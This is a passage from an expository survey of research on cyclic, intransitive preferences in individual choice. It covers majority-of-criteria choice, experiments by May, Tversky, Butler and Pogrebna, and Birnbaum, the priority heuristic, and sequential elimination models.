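Their closest case also shows that near-ties are less likely to produce cycles when rankings have this structure. In a survey of 938 people about the Dutch election of 2017, the conservative VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by only 8 votes and lost to the centre-left D66 by 15. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that helps to reverse both (GroenLinks, VVD, D66). When Barbaro and Kurella drew new samples from the same data, cycles remained very unlikely.

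### Attributes in ordinary choices

The 0.06% figure should not be applied to the criteria within one person, because voters in a country share a political debate that places the parties roughly along a line, while criteria such as salary, location and interesting work need not place jobs along any line. There seems to be no survey of everyday choices comparable to Barbaro and Kurella's, so nobody can say with confidence how strongly the criteria in such choices are correlated, or how often majority comparison would produce cycles.

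There are reasons to expect both positive and negative correlations between criteria. A good manufacturer may make computers that are faster, quieter and more reliable than a bad one's, which would make cycles less likely. But a computer that is worse on every criterion, including value for money, will not sell for long, and a buyer can reject it at once. The options left on the shortlist each have some advantage, like those on an experimenter's menu. The criteria could therefore agree about most of the market but conflict about the few options the buyer compares carefully.

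Kenneth May had bundles of goods in mind, and the structure of bundles may make a majority winner more likely. In *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting*, Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017) calculated the chance of a majority winner when voters have separable preferences over combinations of issues, meaning that what they want on one issue does not depend on the outcome of another. This restriction makes a majority winner more likely under both the profile model and the tally model. Whether it applies to a consumer depends on her criteria. Taste, for example, would not be separable if she likes bread much more when she also has butter.

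### Comparing options by sampling

Choosers with no fixed preference between any two options can also produce cycles. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) studied people who compare two lotteries by imagining one outcome of each and choosing the lottery with the better outcome. If they imagine new outcomes for every comparison, the probability that three comparisons form a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30%.

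Three lotteries reach this maximum. The first pays 2 for certain. The second pays 4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1. The third pays 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing. The first beats the second with probability 2/3, the second beats the third with probability 5/9, and the third beats the first with probability 2/3. All three comparisons go this way in 20/81 of cases and the opposite way in 4/81, so they form a cycle in 8/27 of cases.

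The limit is slightly higher, at 1/3, for a chooser who draws a complete ranking at random for each comparison. Only a chooser who gives equal probability to the three rankings of a rotated profile reaches this limit. The chooser in the opening example who lets one randomly drawn criterion decide does this.

Memory makes cycles less likely. Suppose the chooser compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, and remembers the outcome she imagined for the last lottery during the next comparison. The probability of a cycle is then at most 1/4. Rubinstein and Segal add a helper who wants her to reach a clear ranking and decides the order of the comparisons. With the best order, the maximum probability falls to 1/16 for lotteries with two outcomes each and, by numerical calculation, to about 9% for lotteries with up to three. If the helper can see the first two imagined outcomes before choosing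 the next pair, he can prevent cycles for two-outcome lotteries and limit their probability to 1/32 for three-outcome lotteries.

The 5.6% for random criteria is the share of profiles that are cyclic, whereas Rubinstein and Segal's limits apply to repeated choices between the same three options. Someone who forms a cycle in well over a third of many independent rounds is therefore not sampling in any of these ways. A low rate is harder to interpret because, as Rubinstein and Segal point out, people who rarely form cycles may have transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes, or they may be sampling and have no stable preferences.

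## Experiments on majority-style choice

May tested his argument by asking 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners. According to Moscati, the three partners formed a rotated profile, ranking xyz on intelligence, yzx on looks and zxy on wealth, from best to worst. The students compared two partners at a time and had to pick one. Seventeen of them, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

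This is the cycle that majority rule predicts. All 62 students would have produced it if they had all followed the rule. If they had tossed a coin for each pair instead, about 8 (12.5%) would have produced it and another 8 the reverse cycle. Coin-tossers would produce 17 or more majority cycles in only about one in 800 such experiments. All the cycles Moscati reports also run in the same direction. Indifferent students who picked at random would have produced both cycles equally often, which counts against the critics who blamed May's result on his refusal to accept "indifferent" as an answer.

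The possibility that students changed their minds about what mattered is harder to rule out. Suppose each student judged each pair on a single criterion, drawn at random every time. Each would complete the majority cycle with probability 8/27 and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27. May would then have seen about 18 majority cycles and 2 reverse ones, which is close to what he saw. He concluded that the 17 students had picked whichever partner was better on two criteria out of three. But with only one answer per pair, he could not distinguish a student who counted criteria from one who considered money on one occasion and appearance on another.

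### Papandreou and Rose

May presented his results at a meeting of the Econometric Society in Chicago in December 1952. In the same session, Andreas Papandreou reported finding no evidence against transitivity. He published the final version of his study in 1957.

Papandreou asked 18 students about ten leisure activities, such as a basketball game and a symphony concert. For each of the 45 pairs of activities, he made three bundles of four tickets. With basketball and the symphony, for example, the bundles had three tickets for basketball and one for the symphony, two for each, or one for basketball and three for the symphony. The students compared the bundles in each set two at a time. They made 135 choices in a sitting, too many to remember easily, and came back for six sittings over two and a half weeks.

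Papandreou was testing a probabilistic axiom. It says that if a student chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she should choose x over z at least as often as she chooses y over z. This is stricter than weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that she choose x over z at least half the time. Testing 18 students on 45 sets each gave him 810 tests. At most 101 (12%) could reject the axiom, and he called the evidence for it overwhelming. Moscati points out that nobody knew the statistical properties of the test, so Papandreou had no precise threshold for rejection.

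Moscati considers the two results compatible because May and Papandreou tested different axioms. Their options also differed. Papandreou's three bundles run from mostly basketball to mostly music, with an even split in the middle. Taste for basketball and taste for music give opposite rankings of the bundles, and taste for variety puts the even split first. No criterion puts the even split last, so the rankings are single-peaked and majority rule over them cannot produce a cycle. A student who counted criteria exactly as May described could therefore have passed all 45 of Papandreou's tests.

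For *A Study of Irrational Judgments* (1957), the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students rank 13 crimes by seriousness and then pick the more serious crime in every possible pair, with no ties allowed. The same students repeated the task two months later. Moscati reports that Rose found 341 circular patterns in the first run and 336 in the second, and that only three students produced none. But over 90% of the patterns in the first run did not recur in the second, and the rest involved crimes that the students had initially ranked close together. Rose attributed most of the cycles to carelessness, or to students picking at random between crimes that seemed equally serious.

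Thirteen crimes contain 286 sets of three, so the 74 students had 21,164 chances to form a circle of three crimes. If all 341 patterns were circles of three, the rate was 1.6%, compared with 25% if the students had chosen by tossing a coin. Rose did not arrange his crimes in a rotated profile, so his study gives no rate for options on which the criteria conflict. Its main contribution was the second run, because someone who counts criteria should produce the same cycle again, while someone who was careless usually won't.

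### Do people count attributes?

A cycle is only indirect evidence of counting. J. Edward Russo and Barbara Dosher (1983) looked for more direct evidence by recording people's eye movements as they chose between two options with several attributes. If the eyes move within one option, the person is probably forming an overall value for it. If they jump between the options on the same attribute, the person is probably comparing them one attribute at a time. When the task suited both strategies, people mostly compared attribute by attribute. Even with simple gambles, where an overall value requires combining a prize with its probability, they compared by attribute as often as not. They also simplified the calculations, which made their choices slightly less accurate and led about half of them to violate expected utility systematically.

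Russo and Dosher also described a rule they called "majority of confirming dimensions". Bockenholt and colleagues treat it as a special case of a model in which the chooser goes through the attributes one by one, adds up the differences between the options and stops when one option is far enough ahead, even if some attributes remain. In the majority version, only the direction of each difference counts, so the sum is a running tally of votes.

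Eye movements can't show whether someone is adding differences or counting them, because both require looking at the same things in the same order. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere, since people in later eye-tracking studies of gambles looked mainly within one gamble at a time.

Another approach is to change how many cues (attributes or advisers' opinions) favor each option without changing the options. In *The majority rule in individual decision making* (2006), Zhang, Xiao and Hsee predicted that people would use majority rule more when encouraged to compare options on one cue at a time, and that their choices would depend on which option appeared to win on most cues. Two studies varied how people gave their answers and how the information was laid out. The other two split a cue into several parts or grouped the cues differently. The results supported both predictions.

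The universities example shows why splitting a criterion is a good test of whether people choose by majority. University x beats y on research and impact, and y beats x on teaching. If a guidebook splits teaching into lectures, seminars and supervision, and y is better at all three, then y wins by three criteria to two, although neither university has changed. Someone who counts the criteria each university wins therefore switches from x to y, while someone who adds weighted scores, and divides the old weight for teaching among its three parts, gives the same answer as before.

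Psychologists have found a similar effect, called the frequent-winner effect, when people compare two streams of numbers shown in pairs. People tend to favour the stream that is higher in more of the pairs, even if its total is no larger. A stream of 6, 6 and 3 wins two comparisons against 5, 5 and 9, but only one against 9, 5 and 5, although reordering the numbers does not change their total. Mezzadri and Woodford, in *Sources of imprecision*, changed only how the numbers in two streams were paired, and found that people judged the streams most accurately when the paired numbers were close together. The pairing would not have mattered if people had worked out a value for each stream separately, so their judgments depended on comparisons between simultaneous numbers.

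People could produce some majority-rule cycles without reducing each comparison to a vote. Mezzadri and Woodford fitted some models in which people combine the differences non-linearly and others in which larger differences are noisier. The importance of each mechanism varied from person to person. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) develops a choice model from comparisons of this general kind, and the model predicts majority-rule cycles, among other patterns.

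### Majority rule over chance outcomes

Researchers can test majority rule with gambles, using amounts of money instead of looks or intelligence. The rule becomes "choose the gamble that is more likely to pay the larger prize". In 1959 Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula showed that this relation can be cyclic.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrate the paradox with a fund manager who rewards whichever broker picks the better-performing portfolio. The portfolios are Rubinstein and Segal's three lotteries with one unit added to every payoff: A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B yields $3 million for certain, and C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A is still more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

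A broker who faces one rival at a time should therefore choose A against B, B against C, and C against A. If she relied on transitivity and chose A against C, she would lose more often than she won. Butler and Pogrebna use this to argue that a cycle can be the best policy when only winning matters. For someone who keeps the money her portfolio earns, the size of the payoffs matters too, so the argument does not apply.

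The connection to criteria is easiest to see in one of the sets of gambles from their experiment. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes:

| Gamble | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | £15 | £15 | £3 | £11.00 |
| y | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10.00 |
| z | £27 | £5 | £5 | £12.33 |

If a single draw decides which column pays, the columns act as three criteria. The first ranks the gambles zxy, the second xyz and the third yzx, which is the rotated profile again. If each gamble has a separate draw, any prize from one gamble can be paired with any prize from another, so each comparison of two gambles has nine equally likely pairings instead of three. Majority rule gives the same cycle in both cases, with x over y, y over z, and z over x.

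### Butler and Pogrebna's experiment

Butler and Pogrebna gave 11 such sets to 100 students at the University of Warwick. The students chose between the gambles in pairs, with separate draws, then ranked all three gambles in each set, and finally repeated all the pairwise choices. Butler and Pogrebna did not predict which way the cycles would run. The structure of the gambles favours the majority cycle, but the average prizes resemble those in older experiments on risky choice, where cycles usually run the other way.

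Averaged over the 11 sets, 25% of students formed a cycle in the first round and 24% in the second. Coin-tossing would produce the same rate, so the averages are not evidence of cyclic preferences. But the rate varied widely between sets. In the first round, 8% of students formed a cycle on a set of standard gambles that Butler and Pogrebna included for comparison, while 59% did on the set in the table. If students had transitive preferences and made random errors, the rate could not have exceeded 25%. If they drew a new transitive ranking for every choice, it could not have exceeded a third.

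But all 59 of those students made choices that formed the reverse of the cycle majority rule predicts. They chose the certain £10 over x, the chance of £27 over the certain £10, and x over the chance of £27.

Butler and Pogrebna also found that the students' pairwise choices disagreed systematically with their rankings of three gambles. A student might choose x over y in a pair but rank y above x when z was also there, and no fixed ranking of the gambles could explain both answers.

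### Separating preferences from errors

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected to the statistical tests that Butler and Pogrebna used, because these tests use only how often people choose each option and not which answers occur together. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, imagines someone who always prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, but presses the wrong button in 10% of choices for the first two pairs and 30% for the last. Her choice rates are 90%, 90% and 70%, the same as those of Regenwetter and colleagues' second adviser, and they violate the triangle inequality. A single transitive ranking can therefore produce this violation if some choices are more error-prone than others.

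Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses repeated choices to estimate the error rate. Suppose someone faces the same pair twice in a short session. The model assumes her true preference stays the same and she gives the wrong answer with probability e each time. Her two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 - e). If 18% of repeated choices change, the error rate is 10%.

With three pairs there are eight possible patterns of true preference, two of them cyclic, and each pair has its own error rate. Presenting each pair twice gives 64 combinations of answers. Researchers fit the mixture of patterns and the error rates to the 64 counts, then measure how much worse the best fit becomes if they assume no one has a cyclic preference.

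Repeated cycles provide most of the evidence in this comparison. If the error rate is 10%, someone with a cyclic preference shows the same cycle twice with probability 0.9^6, or 53%. Someone with a transitive preference can do so by making the same mistake twice on one pair and none on the other two, which has probability 0.9^4 × 0.1^2, or less than 1%.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of reverse cycles in three of the 11 sets. In the set from the table, 26 students showed the reverse cycle in both rounds, and the model estimated that 51% truly had that preference. The estimates for the other two sets were 34% and 38%, and the average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%.

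Majority cycles had much weaker support. The estimates were distinguishable from zero in only two sets, and majority rule does not predict a cycle in one of those. In the other, seven students repeated the majority cycle. Birnbaum points out that students who followed the rule should also have produced the cycle in most of the other sets, including the three with the strongest reverse cycles, where nobody repeated the majority cycle.

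The raw counts support him. Majority rule clearly predicts a cycle in seven of the first ten sets (the last set lists its gambles in a different order). In those seven, 100 students had 700 chances to repeat a cycle. They repeated the majority cycle 15 times and the reverse cycle 76 times. If they had chosen by coin toss, they would have repeated each about 11 times.

The model fitted the other two sets well, but not the one in the table. In that set, 33 students formed the reverse cycle in the first round and a different pattern in the second, while only 13 switched to the reverse cycle from another pattern. Random errors should have produced similar numbers in both directions. The ranking task between the rounds, which forced students to put the gambles in a transitive order, may have changed some of their preferences, so the 51% estimate is less reliable than it appears.

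The additive difference model can produce both kinds of cycle. Suppose a prize is worth its amount to the power 0.4, and a difference of d between two prizes counts as d to the power b. If b is 0.7, large differences shrink relative to small ones, and the chooser's choices form the majority cycle in the table. If b is 1.3, large differences grow relative to small ones, and her choices form the reverse cycle. The second case resembles regret theory, in which people especially dislike missing out on a much larger prize.

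The regret explanation works only if the students compared the prizes column by column. Butler and Pogrebna used a separate draw for each gamble, so prizes in the same column were not tied to the same outcome. But they always displayed the prizes in the same positions, so students may have compared the columns anyway. Varying the positions would have tested this.

In his reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) accepted that the evidence for reverse cycles was more convincing, but he still considered the paradox important. By his account, up to 1 in 56 sets of three gambles of this kind have the paradoxical structure, compared with 1 in 18 profiles for the Condorcet paradox with three voters, and no one dismisses the Condorcet paradox as rare. This argument concerns how often majority rule would produce a cycle if people followed it, not whether they do follow it.

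### Sixty answers to each question

In a group study, a cycle rate of 18% could mean that a few people always form cycles or that many people sometimes do. Birnbaum (2021) distinguished between these possibilities by collecting far more data per person. He used four of Butler and Pogrebna's sets, including the one in the table, and presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. He excluded two of the 24 students because their answers looked random.

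This time one draw decided both gambles. The student imagined drawing a red, white or blue marble, and each gamble listed a prize for each colour. To follow majority rule, the student only had to count the colours on which each gamble paid more, so the experiment was a more favourable test of the rule than Butler and Pogrebna's.

Twenty of the 22 students had a transitive pattern as their most common one, and 13 of those usually chose the gamble with the smaller spread of prizes. Seven students showed cycles that errors could not explain. Four of them had reverse cycles, at estimated rates between 8% and 33%. The other three had majority cycles:

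- One had the majority cycle as her true preference an estimated 95% of the time, across all four sets. She was the only student whose answers fitted majority rule throughout.
- Another gave the majority cycle in 110 of 120 opportunities on two of the sets, but nearly always gave a transitive pattern on the other two, where majority rule also predicts a cycle.
- The last one began with mostly transitive patterns and changed after 21 sessions. In the final eight sessions he formed the majority cycle every time.

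(Birnbaum identifies the students only by number; the pronouns are for convenience.)

Over all 30 sessions, the choice rates of the student who changed satisfied the triangle inequality in every set, because his earlier transitive answers offset the later cycles. A test based on the rates alone would have classified him as transitive.

Over the whole experiment, Birnbaum estimates that 9% of true patterns were majority cycles and 5% were reverse cycles. The rate of reverse cycles was about 33% for the same four sets in Butler and Pogrebna's data. Birnbaum suggests that the single draw, the length of the experiment or the different population may have caused the change, but his design can't separate these explanations.

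Some choices fit neither majority nor unanimity. To check attention, Birnbaum included pairs in which one gamble was never worse on any colour and better on at least one, such as prizes of $10, $9 and $8 against $8 for certain. Five students chose the worse gamble more than half the time, and two did so every time. They were otherwise very consistent and seem to have followed a policy of always taking the safer option. Birnbaum acknowledges that the design, in which nearly every choice set a safer gamble against a riskier one, may have encouraged such policies, and that the cycles could have a similar origin.

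Other evidence suggests that people don't compare gambles one outcome at a time, however they weight the differences. If they did, a prize that both gambles pay on red would not affect their choice. But Birnbaum cites an experiment in which people preferred prizes of 2, 40 and 44 to prizes of 2, 10 and 98, and reversed their preference when the shared prize of 2 became 108. He counts more than 40 studies with violations of this type. People who choose like this cannot be following majority rule, because under that rule a shared prize counts for neither gamble.

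### How common majority cycles are

May's 27% and Birnbaum's 9% both come from options that would produce a cycle in anyone who chose by counting criteria. Ordinary options usually would not, since only 5.6% of profiles are cyclic when three criteria rank three options independently. Even if 27% of people always counted criteria, about 1.5% of all people's sets of choices among three such options would form a majority cycle. If only one person in 22 did so, as in Birnbaum's experiment, the figure would be about 0.25%. Both figures would be higher for shortlists on which every option has some advantage, and lower if the criteria tended to agree.

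With only 22 students, the true share of consistent majority choosers could be from well under 1% to over 20%. Gambles may also be a poor guide to other choices, because prizes in pounds share a common scale and people can easily see that a lead of £12 is worth more than a lead of £2. Intelligence, looks and wealth have no such scale, so people are more tempted to count the attributes on which each option wins. To find out how often they do, someone would have to repeat May's experiment and ask each student the same questions many times.

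Still, majority-style choice seems much too rare to support May's claim that utility theory fails even as an approximation in many economic situations. The best-replicated finding is that a minority of people have cyclic preferences for some carefully chosen gambles, and in Butler and Pogrebna's data most of the repeated cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one majority-style choice predicts.

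## How consulting criteria in order produces cycles

A chooser can consult criteria one at a time in a fixed order and choose by the first one that shows a clear difference, instead of counting how many criteria favor each option. A committee works this way if it asks its most senior member first and turns to the next only when the first has no strong view. This procedure can produce cycles with two criteria, while majority rule needs at least three.

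### Why thresholds matter

One version of the rule never produces cycles. The chooser takes whichever of two options is better on her most important criterion. She moves to the next criterion only if they tie exactly, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

Suppose someone compares any two options by the first criterion on which they differ, and she prefers x to y and y to z. Consider the first criterion on which the three options are not all tied. On that criterion, x can't rank below y and y can't rank below z, because either would reverse her preference between that pair. At least one of the two pairs isn't tied, so x ranks above z, and she prefers x to z.

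A lexicographic semiorder adds a threshold. The chooser now moves on whenever the difference on the current criterion is too small to matter, even if it isn't zero. Tversky describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. She counts one candidate as brighter only if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise takes the more experienced one. Suppose three people apply:

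| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 110 | 6 |
| y | 113 | 4 |
| z | 116 | 2 |

She prefers x to y and y to z because of their experience, but z to x because their scores differ by 6 points. The proof of transitivity fails here because "within 3 points of" is not a transitive relation. Two differences that she ignores can add up to one that she acts on, just as each cup of coffee in a series can taste the same as the next although the first and last taste different.

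Tversky thought that people sometimes choose like this outside the laboratory. His example is a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089. Power steering adds $78, which seems negligible next to the price of the car, so he takes it. He reasons the same way about a $47 radio, $64 power brakes and several other extras, until the price reaches $2,593. He may then prefer the basic car after all, because the extras together are not worth $504 to him.

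### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky designed a set of gambles to expose this kind of choice. Each gamble pays a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The card for each gamble gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People could therefore easily see a difference of 25 cents in the prize, but not a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning. Tversky expected some people to choose by prize when two gambles were close together on the list and by probability, or expected value, when they were far apart.

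Consider someone who looks at the probability first and, if the difference is too small, takes the higher prize. Whether her preferences form a cycle depends on how large a difference she ignores. The five gambles contain ten sets of three:

| Largest probability difference ignored | Sets of three that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1/24 | 3 |
| 2/24 | 5 |
| 3/24 | 3 |
| 4/24 | 0 |

At the two extreme thresholds, she always uses the same criterion, so her ranking is edcba or abcde. With any threshold in between, she prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

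Each of her mistakes is small. Picking a over b costs her about 12 cents of expected value, and even picking a over e would cost only 37 cents. Tversky regarded the rule as an approximation that saves effort and usually works well, except when somebody has designed the options to exploit it, as he had.

### The priority heuristic

The lexicographic semiorder leaves open which criterion comes first and how large the threshold is. For choices between gambles, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The priority heuristic*, proposed a specific answer to both questions. If each gamble has at most two outcomes and neither involves a loss, the chooser takes these steps:

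1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain in either gamble, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

(The first threshold is rounded to the nearest number in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on.)

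For example, when the choice is between $100 for certain and a 50% chance of $200, the threshold is $20. The minimum gains differ by $100, so the heuristic picks the certain $100. If the prize rises to $2,000, the threshold rises to $200. The $100 difference is now below the threshold, so the heuristic compares the chances of receiving the minimum gain instead. That chance is 50% for the gamble and 100% for the certain option, so the heuristic picks the gamble.

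Brandstätter and colleagues based the order of the steps on earlier research and a small experiment of their own. They gave 41 students in Linz four choices in which both gambles could pay nothing, and on average 81% preferred the better chance of winning to the larger prize. They describe the one-tenth threshold for gains as a first, crude estimate suggested by the decimal number system.

They also limit the heuristic to difficult choices, in which neither gamble is better in every respect and the expected values are not strikingly different. Without this limit, the heuristic would pick a 50% chance of $5 over a 39% chance of $1,000.

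In Tversky's gambles, the minimum gain is always zero, so the first step never decides. Probability differences of 1/24 and 2/24, about 4 and 8 percentage points, are too small for the second step to decide, so the higher prize wins. When the difference is 3/24 (12.5 points) or more, the higher probability wins. The heuristic picks the higher prize in seven of the ten pairs and the higher probability in the other three (d over a, e over a and e over b). This matches the 2/24 row of the table, where five of the ten sets of three form a cycle, the maximum for five options.

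In a lexicographic semiorder, each person can have a different threshold, and some thresholds produce no cycle. The priority heuristic sets the same threshold for everyone, so it predicts that most people's choices among these gambles will form a cycle.

### The gambling experiment

Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable violations of transitivity, not how common they are, so he first looked for likely subjects. In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. To qualify, a student had to prefer the gamble with the higher prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and to prefer e to a. Eight students qualified, compared with the three or so expected if all 18 had chosen at random.

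The eight students came back for five weekly sessions. They chose between every pair of gambles four times in each session, for a total of 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and at the end of each session the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that a person's majority choices between pairs of options must not form a cycle. For five, the violation was statistically significant. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random choices would be expected to produce as many in the opposite direction.

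His test of the lexicographic semiorder itself was weaker. It rejected the rule for only one student, but it checked only the five pairs he had used to select the students (the four neighbouring pairs, and a and e). Even so, three of the eight students chose a over e at least 60% of the time in the main experiment, after preferring e in the preliminary session.

The choice rates also don't show the sudden change that a fixed threshold implies. The table groups the pairs by their difference in probability and gives the share of choices in which students took the higher prize:

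| Difference in probability | All eight students | Student 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 72% | 81% |
| 2/24 | 63% | 65% |
| 3/24 | 48% | 43% |
| 4/24 | 37% | 15% |

Someone with a fixed threshold and a constant error rate would have one high rate below the threshold and one low rate above it. The average for eight people could decline gradually because their thresholds differ, but that can't explain the figures for Student 1, whose majority choices matched the priority heuristic on all ten pairs. Perhaps this student's threshold varied from one choice to the next, or larger differences counted for more, as in the additive difference model, which includes the lexicographic semiorder as a limiting case.

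The results also do not prove that anyone had cyclic preferences. The adviser who chose the place nearest to her classroom shows that a changing transitive ranking can explain violations of weak stochastic transitivity, although Tversky wrote that inconsistency alone could not. Someone who draws one of the rankings bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd at random for every choice takes the higher prize in three quarters of her choices between neighbouring gambles, yet always picks e over a. These rankings would be strange for anyone to have, but they show why researchers later reanalysed Tversky's data with other tests.

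### How many people choose this way

Brandstätter and colleagues report that the priority heuristic correctly predicts the majority choice in nine of the ten pairs, and that the exception was very close, with 51% choosing a over d. But these majorities provide little evidence about people in general, because they come from the eight students who had qualified by choosing nearly as the heuristic predicts.

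The preliminary results are more informative. Tversky later gave the same test to 36 other students, and 13 qualified, bringing the total with the first group to 21 out of 54, or 39%. A student who used the priority heuristic but made a mistake in one choice out of five would qualify about 85% of the time. So even if every student who qualified had used the heuristic, it would describe only about half of the students. The true share is probably lower, since some would have qualified by chance and others may have used a different threshold.

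The 36 students also saw two altered sets of gambles. One kept the same prizes but widened the steps between the probabilities to 2/24, and only six students met the criterion. The other kept the original probabilities but narrowed the steps between the prizes to 10 cents, and eight students met it. The priority heuristic predicts the same answers in all three sets, because 2/24 is still below its threshold of 10 percentage points and its last step has no threshold. A lexicographic semiorder can explain the result for the wider probabilities if some students ignore a difference of 1/24 but not one of 2/24. If the result for the closer prizes isn't due to chance, it suggests that the size of the difference in prizes mattered too.

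### College applicants

In a second experiment, Tversky asked 36 undergraduates which of two applicants they would admit to college. Each applicant had percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The first session had ten applicants, whose order by intellectual ability was the exact reverse of their order by the other two scores.

Students qualified for the second session if they mostly chose by intellectual ability when applicants were far apart in this order, and by the other two scores when applicants were neighbours. Fifteen of the 36 qualified, whereas only one or two would have if they had all chosen by tossing a coin.

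Tversky then estimated how large a difference in ability each student ignored, divided the students into four groups by this threshold, and invented five new applicants for each group. Two weeks later, the students chose between each pair three times. In 78% of their choices between neighbouring applicants, they picked the one with less intellectual ability. Between the first and last applicants, they picked the one with more ability in 43 of 45 choices.

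In total, 31% of the sets of three applicants formed a cycle. Tversky estimated that 20% would do so if the students' underlying preferences were transitive, and 30% if they used a lexicographic semiorder. One student always chose the applicant with more intellectual ability. The other 14 students each produced more cycles than the transitive model predicted for them.

This experiment fits the rule better than the gambles do, but the instructions may be part of the reason. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor, that the other scores had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. That comes close to telling them to ignore small differences in ability.

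### What the students said

One student in the gambling experiment described the rule almost exactly. He took the higher prize when the difference between two gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. When Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

No one in the second experiment realised that their preferences were intransitive, and a few denied it so firmly that they asked to see the record. After seeing it, one of them said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the lexicographic semiorder to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it before. Most of the students said that people are transitive and should be. They apparently accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it because they hadn't noticed the conflict.

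### Early follow-ups

Several psychologists soon carried out similar studies. In *A Study of Intransitive Preferences using a Think Aloud Procedure*, Montgomery (1977) had people describe their thoughts as they chose, which can help because choice rates alone don't show whether someone skipped a small difference or considered it but gave it little weight. Rob Ranyard (1977), Lindman and Lyons (1978), and Budescu and Weiss (1987) also published follow-ups.

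Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reports that early replications supported Tversky's findings, but more recent research has cast doubt on the strength of the evidence from monetary gambles.

### Eliminating options one criterion at a time

The lexicographic semiorder compares two options, but people often choose from longer lists. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) studies a more general procedure, in which the chooser applies criteria in a fixed order until one option is left. Each criterion removes any option that it ranks below another remaining option. The criteria can be much looser than those in the usual committee model, since they may leave pairs unranked and need not be transitive.

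Suppose someone sees all five of Tversky's gambles at once and ignores probability differences of up to 2/24. She rules out a and b because e's chance of winning is at least 3/24 higher than theirs. Of the remaining gambles, c, d and e, she picks c because it has the largest prize. But she would pick a over c, or b over c, if she saw only that pair.

This kind of elimination can produce cycles in pairwise choices. Manzini and Mariotti mention an experiment by Thomas Waite (2001) in which gray jays could fetch raisins from the end of a tube. All the birds preferred one raisin at 28 cm to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred one raisin at 28 cm to three at 56 cm. A bird would choose this way if it took the larger number of raisins when the difference was two, and the shorter distance when the difference was only one.

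However many criteria she uses to eliminate options, a chooser who picks one option over each of the others in pairs must also pick it when all of them are available. For each rival, the first criterion that ranks the two must favour the chosen option, or it would have lost to that rival in a pair. So no rival can remove it, and each rival is eventually removed.

A polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake breaks this rule. If there are three pieces of different sizes and she is offered any two, she takes the smaller, so the smallest piece wins both of its pairwise comparisons. But when she is offered all three, she may take the middle one. No sequence of eliminations can produce these choices, because her reason for rejecting a piece depends on which other pieces are offered.

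For two criteria, Manzini and Mariotti prove that a pattern of choices is possible if and only if it meets two conditions:

- If the chooser picks an option from each of two menus, she also picks it from the combined menu.
- If she picks steak over fish when those are the only dishes, and also picks steak from a longer menu that includes fish, she never picks fish from a menu in between, with steak, fish and only some of the other dishes.

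Three criteria can produce patterns that two cannot. Manzini and Mariotti give an example with four options, which violates the second condition.

They also prove that if someone chooses by elimination and her pairwise choices contain no cycle, her choices from every menu fit a single transitive ranking, however many criteria she uses. So an observer could not tell from her choices that she had used more than one.

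Experiments that offer only pairs, as Tversky's did, cannot refute this general model, because its criteria may be cyclic and a single criterion can therefore reproduce any set of pairwise choices. Larger menus can test it. If the students had seen all five gambles together, those who always chose by prize would have taken a and those who always chose by probability would have taken e. A student who eliminated gambles in this way and ignored probability differences of up to 1/24, 2/24 or 3/24 would have taken d, c or b respectively.

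## Later tests of lexicographic semiorders and the priority heuristic

Tversky reported statistically significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity for five of his eight preselected students, but Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that his test was wrong. Tversky had compared how well each student's choice rates could be fitted with and without that condition, and had judged the difference against a standard chi-square distribution. That distribution doesn't apply because the condition consists of inequalities. When a student's rates violate them, the closest permitted rates lie on the edge of the permitted region, where the test statistic has a different distribution.

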